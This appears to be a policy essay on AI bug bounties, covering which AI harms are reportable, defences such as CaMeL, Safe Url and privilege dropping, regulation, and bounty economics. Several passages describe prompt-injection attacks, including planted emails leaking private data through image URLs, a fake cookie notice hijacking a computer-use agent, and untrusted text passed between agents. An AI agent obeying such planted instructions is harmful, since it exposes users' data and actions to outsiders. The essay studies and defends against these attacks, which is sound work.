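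Google's case against paying is convincing for individual rude or false answers, because a bounty on each one would reward people for asking a chatbot enough questions. Its point about technical details is weaker. A bounty can collect them too, as Microsoft's does for Copilot, and Google itself planned to explore safe ways of gathering such data for bounty reports. The argument about the user's own session also fails for dangerous biology, where the harm would fall on others.

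In-product feedback suits a user who happens to see one bad answer, but it seems less suited to a researcher who has spent weeks running hundreds of tests. To support that kind of work, Google planned in 2024 to give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks and other excluded problems. A grant pays for the research itself, so the company does not have to decide who found a particular jailbreak first. Google hoped the work would also help it learn to rate jailbreaks and recognise duplicates.

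### Which harms fit a rewarded report

To pay fairly for a report, staff must be able to reproduce the result, judge it against a standard the researcher knew in advance, and distinguish the report from earlier ones. Some kinds of harm meet these conditions much better than others.

| Harm | What a researcher could submit | Suitability for a bounty |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's text makes an agent leak data | The attack, its effect on a test account and its success rate | Good |
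| A jailbreak gives detailed help with a biological weapon | Answers to the vendor's fixed questions | Good, but only in a private programme |
| An agent does serious damage with no attacker involved | The task, the agent's actions and how often they recur | Fair, if the vendor has said what the agent must not do |
| A tool treats groups of people differently | Results from many matched cases | Fair, if the vendor has set a standard |
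| A chatbot makes a false or offensive statement | One conversation | Poor |
| A model produces sexual images of children | A description without the images | Unsuitable; needs a legal reporting channel |

A single rejected CV proves almost nothing about whether an AI screening tool discriminates. But a researcher could give the tool 200 pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, with one name in each pair from ethnic group A and the other from ethnic group B. If the tool recommended 120 applicants from group A and 90 from group B, chance would be an unlikely explanation, and the vendor's staff could rerun the test. The vendor would still have to decide how large a gap counts as a flaw, and whether a second researcher who got a similar result with different names had found a new flaw.

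False statements are usually easy to check, but a model can make any number of them. A report that a search assistant regularly gives the wrong emergency number for a particular country would be stronger, because the error is specific, repeatable and potentially fatal. Under Google's approach, users would still report it through the feedback button, just as they would report a complaint about the assistant's tone.

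## The case that bounties do not suit flaws that cannot be patched

Vendors offer bounties on the assumption that engineers can fix what researchers report. That assumption holds poorly for indirect prompt injection. An engineer can stop an assistant from obeying one email, but the model will still tend to follow instructions it finds in other emails. If that tendency is the flaw, a vendor could pay for reports of it for years without getting much closer to removing it.

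OpenAI makes a version of this argument. It keeps model safety issues out of its security bounty on the grounds that they are not discrete bugs with a direct fix and that dealing with them often takes "substantial research and a broader approach". The rules list jailbreaks, offensive answers and hallucinations as examples, but not planted emails, and they make an exception for model output with a directly verifiable effect on the security of an OpenAI service. The same reasoning could extend to prompt injection, but OpenAI's rules did not go that far.

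Google similarly describes abuse risks as "often inherent to product features" in its rules for product abuse. One example is a social network that lets people import their contacts to see which friends use it. A spammer could use this feature to build a large database of users, so the remedy is to limit how many contacts anyone can look up in a given time. Google has offered up to $13,337 for reports of such risks, so it evidently does not think a flaw must be completely removable to qualify for a bounty.

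### The comparison with SQL injection

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published a more technical form of the objection in December 2025. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, one of the agency's technical directors, warns security staff against treating the two problems as alike.

In SQL injection, the database attack mentioned earlier, someone types a command in the database language SQL where a program expects a name. The fix is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the database a command with a gap in it and supplies the name separately. Because the command is already set, the database can only treat the typed text as a name to search for.

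Current language models do not separate instructions from outside text, because both reach them as a single sequence of tokens (words or parts of words). A developer can mark an email as data or train the model to ignore instructions inside it, but the model still processes the marks and the email in the same way. David C describes these methods as attempts to impose a distinction on a technology that does not have one.

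David C prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using its privileges on the attacker's behalf. He doubts that programmers can fix this flaw in a language model as they can in an ordinary program. He therefore advises companies to make attacks less likely and less harmful, and to consider not using a model where they cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

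OpenAI broadly agrees about the prospects for a fix. In the same month it wrote that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", Fortune (2025) reported. According to The Decoder, it hoped to reduce the real-world risk by finding attacks and countering them quickly.

None of this settles whether vendors should pay for reports. David C's article is about design and doesn't discuss bounties. His argument also concerns the model, but an assistant includes a good deal of ordinary software that fetches email, displays answers and carries out actions. Vendors can repair that software at three levels. The assistant in the earlier example had five kinds of outside content and four capabilities, which made 20 paths from content to capability. An engineer might close one path, such as the one from emails to the calendar. She might instead limit a capability. Requiring the user's confirmation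 for every calendar change, for example, would cover all five paths to the calendar. A design in which outside text cannot choose the assistant's actions would aim to cover all 20.

### Closing one path

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an attack as a source combined with a sink. The source is a way to influence the assistant, such as an email, and the sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as opening a web address. OpenAI found that the most effective attacks had come to resemble the tricks people play on customer service staff, and that filters on incoming text usually missed them. A company limits the refunds its staff can give because it does not expect them to spot every liar, and OpenAI likewise tries to limit the damage an attack can do when ChatGPT is fooled.

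One result is Safe Url, a safeguard designed to detect when ChatGPT is about to send a third party information from the conversation. Safe Url then either shows the user the information and asks her to confirm, or blocks the request and tells ChatGPT to find another way to do the task. OpenAI says most of the attacks it knows of fail earlier because the model refuses to cooperate. It gives no figures for this, and could not count attacks it failed to notice.

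This kind of repair is useful but narrow. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) presents the safeguards as protection against one class of attack, which leaks data inside a web address. They would not stop an attacker from deleting a meeting. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on a security blog, adds that some OpenAI developers might not know about the safeguard and might leave it out of their products. An outsider who found such a product would have an excellent bounty report, because OpenAI would already have the fix.

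A vendor could instead try to block the source with a better filter, but *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) cites tests in which attackers who adapted to their target got past twelve recent defences.

### Limiting what the assistant may do

David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Willison and another developer. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. An assistant that had just read a stranger's email could then do only what the company would let the stranger do.

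Dongol, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, proved that a strict version of this rule works under certain assumptions. As soon as the assistant reads outside text, the software permanently withdraws every tool that a planted instruction could use. An attacker then learns no more than he would if the assistant ignored the instruction. The proof assumes, among other things, that a trusted component has fixed the plan beforehand and that each planted instruction triggers only one action. Timing also matters, because an assistant that reads the email and then a private record before losing its ability to send messages could send that record to the attacker.

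An assistant that loses its email tool when it reads a message is less useful, because it cannot reply to the message. Dongol notes that a system that refused every action would pass his security test, so a developer has to check separately that the assistant is still useful.

OpenAI has released a milder restriction called Lockdown Mode. It limits outgoing network requests that could carry data to an attacker, according to the company's help page (quoted in Willison, 2026). Planted instructions can still reach ChatGPT and make its answers wrong.

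Asking the user for permission preserves more of the assistant's functions, but whether it works depends on small details. In one of Dongol's examples, Alice approves a reply to an email. If her approval covers whatever message the assistant sends next, the assistant may first obey a planted instruction and use the approval to send her private data. Her reply then fails because the approval has been used. If she approves the exact text of the reply, the assistant cannot send the private data in its place. A researcher who found the first kind of approval in a real product could report a specific error with an obvious fix.

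In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, a study mainly by Microsoft researchers, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) warn that users who see too many approval prompts start approving them without thinking. They propose that software ask only when it cannot verify that an action is safe. The software labels each piece of data by whether its source is trusted and who may read it, and anything made from two pieces takes on the restrictions of both. If Ann, Ben and Carol may read one file, and Ben, Carol and Dan may read another, the assistant can send a summary of both to Ben or Carol without asking.

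The researchers tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. When an agent running o3-mini, an older OpenAI model, needed approval for every consequential action, it completed 24.3% of the tasks without having to ask. Adding labels raised this to 35.5%. The full design, which also hid untrusted text from the model where possible and told it the security rules, reached 59.1%.

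Many of the remaining questions arise when a task depends on what an outsider wrote. If an email lists ten jobs, the full design lets the user vouch for the email once instead of approving ten actions. This saves her time, but she may also vouch for an instruction hidden in the email. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could manipulate what users see and leave the design of safer prompts to future work.

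### Keeping outside text away from decisions

A more thorough fix keeps outside text away from the model that chooses the actions. CaMeL, a design published in 2025 by researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, does this by dividing the work between two models.

Suppose a worker asks her AI assistant to find the notes from Monday's meeting and email a summary to a colleague. A planning model receives her request and a description of the available tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program to fetch the notes, have them summarised, and send the summary to the colleague. Ordinary software then runs the program. To get the summary, the software gives the notes to another model, which has no tools, and stores the result without showing it to the planning model. Before each action, the software checks where the data came from and whether the company's policy allows the action. The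 policy might forbid sending private notes to anyone not entitled to read them.

If an attacker hides an instruction in the notes to email them to his address, the second model may try to follow it, but it can only write text. The program has no step for emailing the attacker, and nothing in the notes can add one. The attacker could still make the summary misleading. A fixed program alone might not have stopped EchoLeak, because the data left through an image in an answer the user had asked for. The policy would also have to treat loading an outside image as sending data.

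Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL in systems where a main agent delegates work to specialised ones. They extended AgentDojo to do this and ran 949 attacks on each model in each arrangement. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | Without CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
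| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | 12.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

The few attacks that got past CaMeL all worked because the main agent pasted untrusted text from one agent into its instructions to another, which treated the text as a genuine request. In a separate demonstration, an instruction planted in a database of job applicants reached a messaging agent this way. The agent sent the summary the user wanted, but also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers' new version, multi-CaMeL, passes instructions and data between agents through separate channels.

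GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro account for almost all of the averages. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack on its own, although Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that it might not resist attackers who adapt. They also ran CaMeL without its data policies, so the results show the effect of separating planning from outside text, not the effect of the whole design.

On a different benchmark, which simulates industrial maintenance work, CaMeL reduced the share of tasks the agents completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two models.

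Most of the failures occurred because the planning model had to write the program before anyone had seen the data. If the first result shows that the task needs an extra step, the agent cannot add it. A request such as "do what the client's email asks" is especially difficult because the user wants the email to determine the actions. Other defences share this problem with CaMeL. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 41 defences, found that most could not support tasks that depend on the content of outside text.

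Planning ahead is harder still for an agent that operates a computer through its screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model prepare for events such as cookie notices and failed clicks. Its programs had about 40 branches on average, compared with about four for AgentDojo tasks. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of the best unrestricted ones. An attacker could also exploit a branch already in the program. The researchers put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and an agent that tried to close the notice went to the attacker's website.

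### Which reports a vendor can act on

These designs weaken the objection to bounties because they turn part of a vague problem into specific ones. A model's general tendency to follow instructions in outside text provides no clear boundary that an attacker can be shown to have crossed. Once software is supposed to keep that text out of an agent's instructions, any text that gets through is evidence of a bug. Peters-Gill and colleagues discuss two weaknesses that other researchers found in CaMeL. Its software can lose track of a value's dependence on untrusted data, and its method of retrying failed steps can leak information. Both problems are in particular pieces of code, so engineers can work on them even if nobody changes how language models read text.

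Vendors can also act on many reports about today's assistants. The most useful ones show both how an attacker's instructions reach the assistant and what harmful action they cause, such as an email that makes the assistant load an outside image with private data in its URL. A report might also reveal a missing confirmation step or a product that lacks a safeguard its vendor uses elsewhere. Engineers have little to fix if a researcher shows only that a hidden sentence makes the assistant answer in rhyme. They also have little to fix if a report only gives new wording for an attack whose harmful action they have already blocked, although the wording may be useful for training the model.

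Some cases are less clear because the attacker gets information that the assistant is supposed to give out. Dongol's comparison with an assistant that ignores planted instructions would help staff judge these cases. Suppose a user has told her assistant to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker who obtains the calendar through a planted instruction gains nothing he couldn't have got by requesting a meeting. If he also obtains a password reset code, which a meeting request wouldn't have given him, the vendor should treat the report as a security flaw.

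OpenAI described its controls on outgoing data on 11 March 2026. Two weeks later it opened its safety bounty, which accepts reports of attacks in which a stranger's text hijacks an agent. OpenAI didn't say that the controls led to the bounty, but a company with such controls has more use for reports that show where they fail.

Google's first-year results also count against the strongest version of the objection. Google made changes in response to AI reports about as often as it did in response to bounty reports generally, and it should have made them less often if most AI flaws were impossible to repair. The comparison does not show how many of the changes blocked only one route of attack and how many addressed a deeper weakness.

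A series of narrow reports can justify a broader change if the vendor looks at what they have in common. Suppose it receives 20 valid reports in a year, and in 12 of them the data leaves through an outside image. Blocking outside images would probably be better than making 12 separate repairs. If the 20 attacks instead all begin with an email but send data out in many different ways, blocking each way will not keep up with new attacks, and the vendor has a stronger reason to prevent email text from influencing which actions the AI takes. Microsoft's experience looks more like the second case, since EchoLeak and the ReLeak attacks all began with an email but sent data out in different ways.

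The number of reports is a poor guide by itself, because researchers tend to look where they expect to be paid, and all 20 reports could come from one person using automated tools. The vendor also cannot learn from the reports how much less useful a redesign would make the product. It would have to test that on the tasks its customers do, and might accept the loss for an assistant that can make payments but not for one that only summarises newsletters.

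David C fears that companies are repeating the history of SQL injection with generative AI. He recalls that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already depended on SQL and few had protected themselves. Safer defaults became common only after a decade of breaches. Bounty reports could give vendors some of the evidence that breaches provide, before the breaches happen, if someone with the authority to redesign the product reads the reports as a group.

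## The case that pledges, law and reputation explain the programmes

A vendor might open an AI bounty even if it expected few useful reports. It may have promised a government that it would, or expect a law to require something similar. It may want researchers to report findings privately instead of publishing them, and it may want customers to see it as a company that welcomes scrutiny. A vendor with only these reasons would care more about having a programme than about what the programme found.

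### The White House pledge

On 21 July 2023, the US government announced voluntary commitments on AI from seven companies. *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023), a notice from the American standards body ANSI, names them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the fourth of eight commitments, published in full in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies agreed to "incent third-party discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities". They could set up bounties, contests or prizes, or add AI systems to their existing bug bounties.

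Google tied its bounty to this pledge when it published its AI criteria that October. It called the expansion one of the most important steps in implementing the White House commitments and gave its purpose as "to foster third-party discovery and reporting", which is almost the wording of the pledge. This is the best direct evidence for this explanation. But on the same day, Richardson and Hansen gave a reason that did not depend on the pledge. They wrote that Google had long supported outside research, and had joined the pledge, because outsiders discover some of the biggest vulnerabilities. Both statements can be true, since a company will readily promise what it already does or plans to do.

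The pledge also required very little. It covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, and it listed GPT-4 among the existing models. Bing Chat ran on GPT-4, so the pledge, read literally, did not require Microsoft to offer a bounty for it. *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), an Associated Press report published by PBS, noted that the commitments did not specify who would hold the companies to account.

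Google could have kept its promise by adding a sentence about AI products to its existing bounty, but it wrote detailed rules on matters such as prompt injection and model theft. It arguably fell short of the pledge by excluding jailbreaks and most other harmful output, since the pledge's example of a weakness was "unsafe behaviors". The pledge may therefore help to explain why Google announced an expansion in 2023, but it explains little about which flaws Google chose to pay for.

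### What the order of events can show

WinBuzzer reported in April 2023 that Microsoft was accepting bounty reports about Bing Chat. OpenAI opened its own bounty that month. The pledge came three months later, so it cannot have caused either programme. Microsoft's dedicated AI bounty followed the pledge by 83 days and Google's criteria followed it by 97, so the pledge could still have led the two companies to write special rules for AI.

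The order of events alone does not prove that the pledge led to the bounties. The sudden popularity of chatbots could have prompted both. The companies might also have been planning the new rules already in July and promised something they were about to do anyway. Microsoft published its severity categories for AI flaws in August, within weeks of the pledge, which suggests that some of the work had begun earlier. Or the pledge might have led the companies to start the bounties a few months sooner than they otherwise would have, in 2024.

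The effect of expected regulation is harder to date than that of a promise, because companies can respond to a law years before it exists. President Biden signed an order on AI, *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), four days after Google's announcement. Google may have wanted to act first, or the dates may be a coincidence. The order required developers of the most powerful models to report on their safety tests, but did not require them to pay outsiders who found flaws.

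Later events count somewhat against fear of American regulation as the main reason. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Microsoft expanded its Copilot bounty the next month, and Google opened its dedicated AI programme that October. If the companies had been paying for reports of AI flaws mainly to satisfy Washington, they would have had less reason to continue after the revocation. They might still have had European law in mind, though, or have thought that closing a bounty would look bad.

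A better test would be whether the companies that signed changed their rules more after July 2023 than similar companies that nobody had asked to sign. This would be hard to do well because few suitable companies remain for the comparison. The seven signatories included most of the leading American developers, and eight more companies had joined them by September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

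### What European law requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, applies to "products with digital elements", a category that includes most software people install. Manufacturers must publish and enforce a policy on coordinated disclosure, provide a contact address for reports, and fix vulnerabilities without delay. If a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, it must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Under the text as adopted, these notification duties apply from 11 September 2026 and most of the others from 11 December 2027. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

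None of these duties requires a manufacturer to pay researchers. The Act's preamble mentions bug bounties, but only as something manufacturers should be able to offer. A company can comply with an email address, a published policy and staff who act on reports. In the survey by Piao and colleagues, 16% of AI vendors already had a disclosure policy without payment. The 36% with no reporting channel would need one for any covered product they sell in the EU. The Act therefore explains well why a vendor would open a reporting channel, but it doesn't explain a $30,000 reward.

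The notification duty does give vendors an indirect reason to pay for bug reports, because learning of a flaw before it is attacked may spare them from having to notify. The duty begins when a malicious attacker uses a flaw, not when a researcher demonstrates it in good faith. Microsoft said nobody had exploited EchoLeak, so a similar case today would not require an early warning. If criminals found and used such a flaw first, the vendor could have 24 hours to tell the authorities about it. Microsoft took nearly five months to fix EchoLeak.

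Cloud-hosted office software is only partly within the Act, which covers a manufacturer's remote processing if an installed product needs it to perform one of its functions. Copilot in the desktop version of Outlook is probably covered, because it doesn't work without Microsoft's servers. The same assistant on a web page is probably outside the Act because it is a standalone online service. Another EU law, the NIS2 directive, requires large cloud providers to manage security risks, including how they handle and disclose vulnerabilities, but it doesn't require them to pay bounties either.

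The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to recommending bounties. It is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it. The safety and security chapter, which is for developers of the most advanced models, lists bug bounties among examples of how to monitor a model after release. The list also includes user feedback and anonymous reporting channels, so a signatory can choose those instead. The code is also about models, whereas several of the EchoLeak failures were in the software around the model.

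The Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act were still under negotiation in 2023, so vendors could have been preparing for these laws when they opened their AI bounties. Google's two announcements that October referred to the White House but not to any European law.

### Bounties as cheap labour

Some critics think vendors have a simpler motive, which is to get skilled work at a low price. For *Bounty Everything*, Ellis and Stevens (2022) interviewed hackers about their working lives and concluded that bounty hunting is a form of gig work. Companies pay by the bug, each sets its own conditions, and the hunters have none of the job security of in-house security staff.

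Suppose ten researchers each spend 100 hours testing an assistant, and two of them find the same critical prompt injection. The first to report it earns $8,000, Microsoft's top award for such a flaw, which works out to $80 an hour. The other nine earn nothing, so the group averages $8 an hour. An employer would have to pay for all 1,000 hours of testing.

AI flaws may make this worse, because a researcher has to repeat an attack many times and document it fully to earn the whole award.

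Published averages are of little use in assessing this problem. Microsoft's average payment per rewarded researcher fell from $49,000 to about $35,000 in its latest year as the number of rewarded researchers grew from 344 to 562, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges* (2026). Those averages exclude researchers who earned nothing and don't show how many hours anyone worked.

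One reply is that nobody has to take part, and that many people have other reasons for looking. *Accusation, Trust, and the Future of Vulnerability Disclosure* (Simpson, 2026) cites a 2016 survey by the NTIA, a US government agency, in which most researchers did not expect money for reporting a flaw. Far more (70%) expected regular updates on what the vendor was doing about it. The survey predates AI bounties, and people who do this work for a living may feel differently. The vendor in the example also received one useful report rather than 1,000 hours of useful work, and employees who found nothing would at least have told it where they had looked.

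*Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2024) uses game theory to model a software vendor, the ethical hackers it invites to look for flaws, and the malicious hackers who might find them first. In the model, a bounty raises the vendor's expected profit, but the vendor also releases its software earlier and with more flaws.

Suppose another month of testing would remove ten flaws but cost the vendor $2 million in delayed sales. If each remaining flaw would cost it $300,000 on average, the testing saves $3 million and is worth doing. Now suppose a bounty lets outsiders find half of the flaws before any attacker does, for $20,000 each. The average cost per flaw falls to $160,000, so the testing saves only $1.6 million and the vendor is better off releasing immediately.

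Users may lose from an early release, since they bear some of the harm from attacks and the vendor considers only its own losses. This is a prediction from a model, not evidence that Google or Microsoft released an AI feature early because it had a bounty. In the model, the vendor also has a strong interest in receiving reports, because a bounty that nobody used would not make early release safer.

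### Who decides when a flaw becomes public

Ellis and Stevens were also concerned about companies' control over the hunters' work. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Condemns "Uncoordinated" Zero Day Disclosures*, a researcher under coordinated disclosure typically keeps a flaw private for 90 days and usually receives credit and payment in exchange. The vendor decides whether the flaw is eligible and how serious it is. A researcher who thinks the vendor has underrated her finding can publish it, but she may lose the payment if she publishes too early. Anthropic's ban on publishing jailbreaks without its permission is stricter.

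Vendors reply that they need time. If Aim Security had published EchoLeak on the day it found the flaw, anyone could have copied the attack for months before Microsoft stopped it. This is a convincing reason to keep a flaw secret until it is fixed. It is a weaker reason afterwards for an AI assistant that runs on the vendor's servers, because customers have no update to install. Critics quoted by CPO Magazine also consider 90 days outdated when models like Anthropic's Mythos could find hundreds of bugs within minutes. Others may soon find a flaw even if the researcher who discovered it keeps quiet.

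Bug bounty programmes offer researchers legal protection as well as money. In the NTIA survey, 60% of researchers cited the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a vendor. A safe harbour reduces that threat, but the vendor sets its terms and can withdraw it. Simpson recalls that Voatz, which made a voting app, removed its legal protections for independent researchers in 2020 after a dispute with a team from MIT. HackerOne, the platform that hosted Voatz's programme, then dropped the company.

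The limits of a bounty's safe harbour matter especially for AI. If a bounty protects only work within its scope, someone who tests a chatbot for bias may have no protection. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI companies' terms of service, meant to prevent misuse, also discourage good-faith safety research. Some researchers fear that a company will suspend their accounts or sue them. The paper proposes that companies promise not to do either in response to good-faith research, whether or not it is part of a company programme. It argues that the companies' own access schemes are a poor substitute, partly because they aren't independent of the companies' interests.

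A legislature could protect researchers without relying on vendors' promises. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure rules, reported in May that a planned reform of the UK's computer misuse law would protect roughly 300 researchers.

### The Nightmare Eclipse dispute

On 2 April 2026, a researcher using the name Nightmare Eclipse published a working attack on an unpatched flaw in Microsoft Defender, the security software built into Windows. *Windows Zero-Days* (Burnel, 2026) reports ten such releases by 8 September. The flaws were in Windows components, not AI features, but the researcher's dispute was with the Microsoft department that also handles reports about Copilot.

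Microsoft replied on 27 May in a blog post, *A shared responsibility* (2026), saying that publishing attack code for unpatched flaws was "never justifiable". It said its Digital Crimes Unit would continue to bring cases against attackers and "those that enable their criminal activity". Many researchers read this as a threat to prosecute people for publishing. On 1 June Microsoft said it had "no intention to pursue action against individuals conducting or publishing their security research", but would still work with the police when someone broke the law and harmed its customers (SecurityWeek, *Microsoft Tries to Calm Legal Threat Fears After Zero-Day Disclosure Backlash*).

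In September the researcher identified himself as Abdelhamid Naceri, a former Microsoft employee (Kovacs, 2026, *Nightmare Eclipse Drops New Microsoft Defender Exploit After Revealing Identity*). He had worked in the department he was now fighting. Much of what happened between him and Microsoft remains in dispute, and he has admitted that one of his claims was false, according to a Russian news report (Хакер, 2026, *Nightmare Eclipse раскрыл свою личность и опубликовал новый 0-day-эксплоит*).

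| Question | The researcher's account | Microsoft's account |
|---|---|---|
| Did he report the flaws first? | He said that he had | Nobody shared the details with it before release |
| Did Microsoft withhold pay and credit? | He alleged that it did for some flaws | It pays and credits researchers who disclose responsibly (a general statement, not about his reports) |
| Did it shut him out? | He alleged that it deleted his reporting account | It accepts reports from anyone, whatever their history |
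| Did it sue him? | He claimed that it had, then admitted that this was a lie | It does not intend to pursue people for research |
| Why did he lose his job? | He said that Microsoft gave no real reason | An email he published cites concern that he had told outsiders about a vulnerability |

SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft disabled Naceri's account on the reporting portal, which supports part of the third allegation. Burnel's report on the dismissal relies almost entirely on Naceri's own version of events. According to Naceri, a German labour court upheld the dismissal, and Microsoft had not publicly replied to his story by mid-September.

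Experts disagreed about who was more at fault. Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bounty, told CyberScoop that researchers give vendors free labour and have no duty to follow the vendor's timetable. In her view, the researcher had broken no rule. Andrew Morris, the founder of the security firm GreyNoise, called the researcher "extremely petty" and said people shouldn't present something as a gift and then be angry when nobody pays for it, but he also thought Microsoft had made matters worse. According to CyberScoop's *Nightmare Eclipse incident shows the researcher-vendor fights may never fully go away*, attackers exploited three of the first six flaws before Microsoft patched them. This supports Microsoft's argument for private reporting, whatever the company had done to provoke the researcher.

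The case is weaker evidence about bounties than it first appeared. In August, eSecurity Planet described it as partly a quarrel over unpaid rewards. A month later, Naceri said of his dismissal that "it was never about the bounties" and presented the releases as a protest against the dismissal. If so, a more generous reward might have made no difference. He continued after revealing his name, and Goodin describes a further release, SignDrop, in *Windows 0-day dropped by disgruntled researcher hands hackers System rights*.

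Another researcher, Ammar Askar, said his last dealings with Microsoft's security team had gone so badly that he would publicly disclose any flaws he found from then on in VS Code, the company's code editor. He then released one that let attackers steal GitHub login tokens, CyberScoop reported. Like anyone who does this, he gave up the chance of a bounty. Bounties give a vendor some influence over publication by researchers who want the money, but a vendor that treats researchers badly can lose the cooperation of even those who would have reported a flaw for nothing.

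## Do rewards bring in findings worth their cost?

A vendor that runs a bug bounty pays rewards for valid reports and pays staff to read every report, including the worthless ones. Vendors often announce how much they spent on rewards, but seldom how much they spent on reviewing reports.

*Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021) cites an analysis that put the average annual cost of a public bounty at $85,000, less than the cost of two software engineers in the UK. That figure left out bounty platforms' fees and the staff time spent sifting reports.

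### What a report costs and what it brings in

Let N be the number of reports a vendor receives in a year, and q the share that are both valid and new. Each of those is worth v to the vendor and earns its finder a reward of R. Every report, good or bad, costs t to triage. The bounty's net value is then:

N[q(v − R) − t]

Vendors don't publish most of the figures needed for this calculation, so the ones here are invented. Suppose a vendor receives 1,000 reports, a valid finding is worth $25,000, the reward is $5,000 and triage costs $400 a report. The vendor then gains $20,000 from each valid finding after paying the reward, and spends $400,000 on triage. If 10% of the reports are valid, it gains $2 million from the findings, or $1.6 million after triage. If only 1% are valid, it gains $200,000 from the findings and loses $200,000 overall. The break-even share of valid reports is the triage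 cost per report divided by the gain per valid finding, which here is $400/$20,000, or 2%.

The break-even share doesn't depend on the number of reports, so a vendor that loses money on the average report will lose more if it attracts more reports of the same quality.

The value of a finding is the hardest number to estimate. One method is to multiply the damage an attack would cause by the chance that an attacker would exploit the flaw before the vendor fixed it. A 5% chance of $500,000 in damage gives the $25,000 used here. If attackers get better tools and the chance rises to 20%, the same finding is worth $100,000, and the vendor breaks even if only about 0.4% of reports are valid.

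The estimate should also count only the value that the bounty adds. If the vendor's own testers would have found half of the flaws just as quickly, the average finding is worth $12,500. With 10% of reports valid, the gain then falls from $1.6 million to $350,000. The share of reports that must be valid to break even rises above 5%.

### Why unlikely claims are worth sending

A researcher profits on average if her chance of payment multiplied by the reward exceeds the cost of her effort. If she spends 20 hours on a report and values her time at $50 an hour, her cost is $1,000, so she needs a better than 20% chance of earning a $5,000 reward.

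Someone who asks a chatbot to write a report might spend $5, counting a few minutes of attention and the price of the model. At that cost, a report is worth sending if it has just over a one in 1,000 chance of being valid. The vendor in the example needs at least one report in 50 to be valid, so it loses money on average from reports with chances between those two figures, even though the senders profit. If people send 1,000 reports that each have a one in 1,000 chance, the senders roughly cover their costs and the vendor loses about $380,000.

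With these invented figures, the problem begins when a report costs less than $100 to prepare. At exactly $100, the sender and the vendor both need a 2% chance of success to break even. Few people could research and write a convincing report by hand for less than $100, although automatic scanners were producing cheap reports long before chatbots.

Raising the reward to $15,000 makes the problem worse if nothing else changes. Someone whose report costs $5 now needs only a one in 3,000 chance of being paid to break even, while the vendor needs 4% of reports to be valid. The vendor has to hope that the larger reward also attracts better researchers.

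A vendor can also make weak reports less worthwhile to send. Microsoft does this by paying a tenth of the normal award for an incomplete report. A $100 deposit, refunded only for valid reports, would have a similar effect. The person with the $5 report would then need about a 2.1% chance of success to break even. But a deposit would also deter a student who had found a real flaw and couldn't spare $100.

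Vendors can also invite only researchers with good records. According to Sridhar and Ng, public programmes attract on average 3.5 times as many hackers as private ones, but about ten times as many invalid reports. GitHub took a similar approach when it reserved its best rates for an invited group.

### Google's reward increase of July 2024

*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) examines what a vendor gets when it pays more. The researchers, who work at Google Research, had access to the company's internal records. In July 2024, Google raised the rewards in its main bounty, which had changed little since 2013. The maximum for flaws in Tier 0, the systems where a breach could have global impact, went from $31,337 to $101,010. Rewards for the lowest tier stayed the same.

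The researchers counted the distinct, confirmed vulnerabilities that people reported each month in 2023 and 2024. Their main dataset has 957 flaws from 487 people. It includes flaws from Google's cloud bounty, which split off from the main bounty in October 2024 and also paid the higher rates. They compared this dataset with Google's abuse and open-source bounties, whose reward tables did not change.

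After the increase, the average number of flaws rose 37%, from about 35 a month to 48, and the average payment per flaw rose 177%, from $1,507 to $4,175. Dividing the first percentage by the second gives an elasticity of 0.21, so a doubling of the average payment went with about a fifth more flaws.

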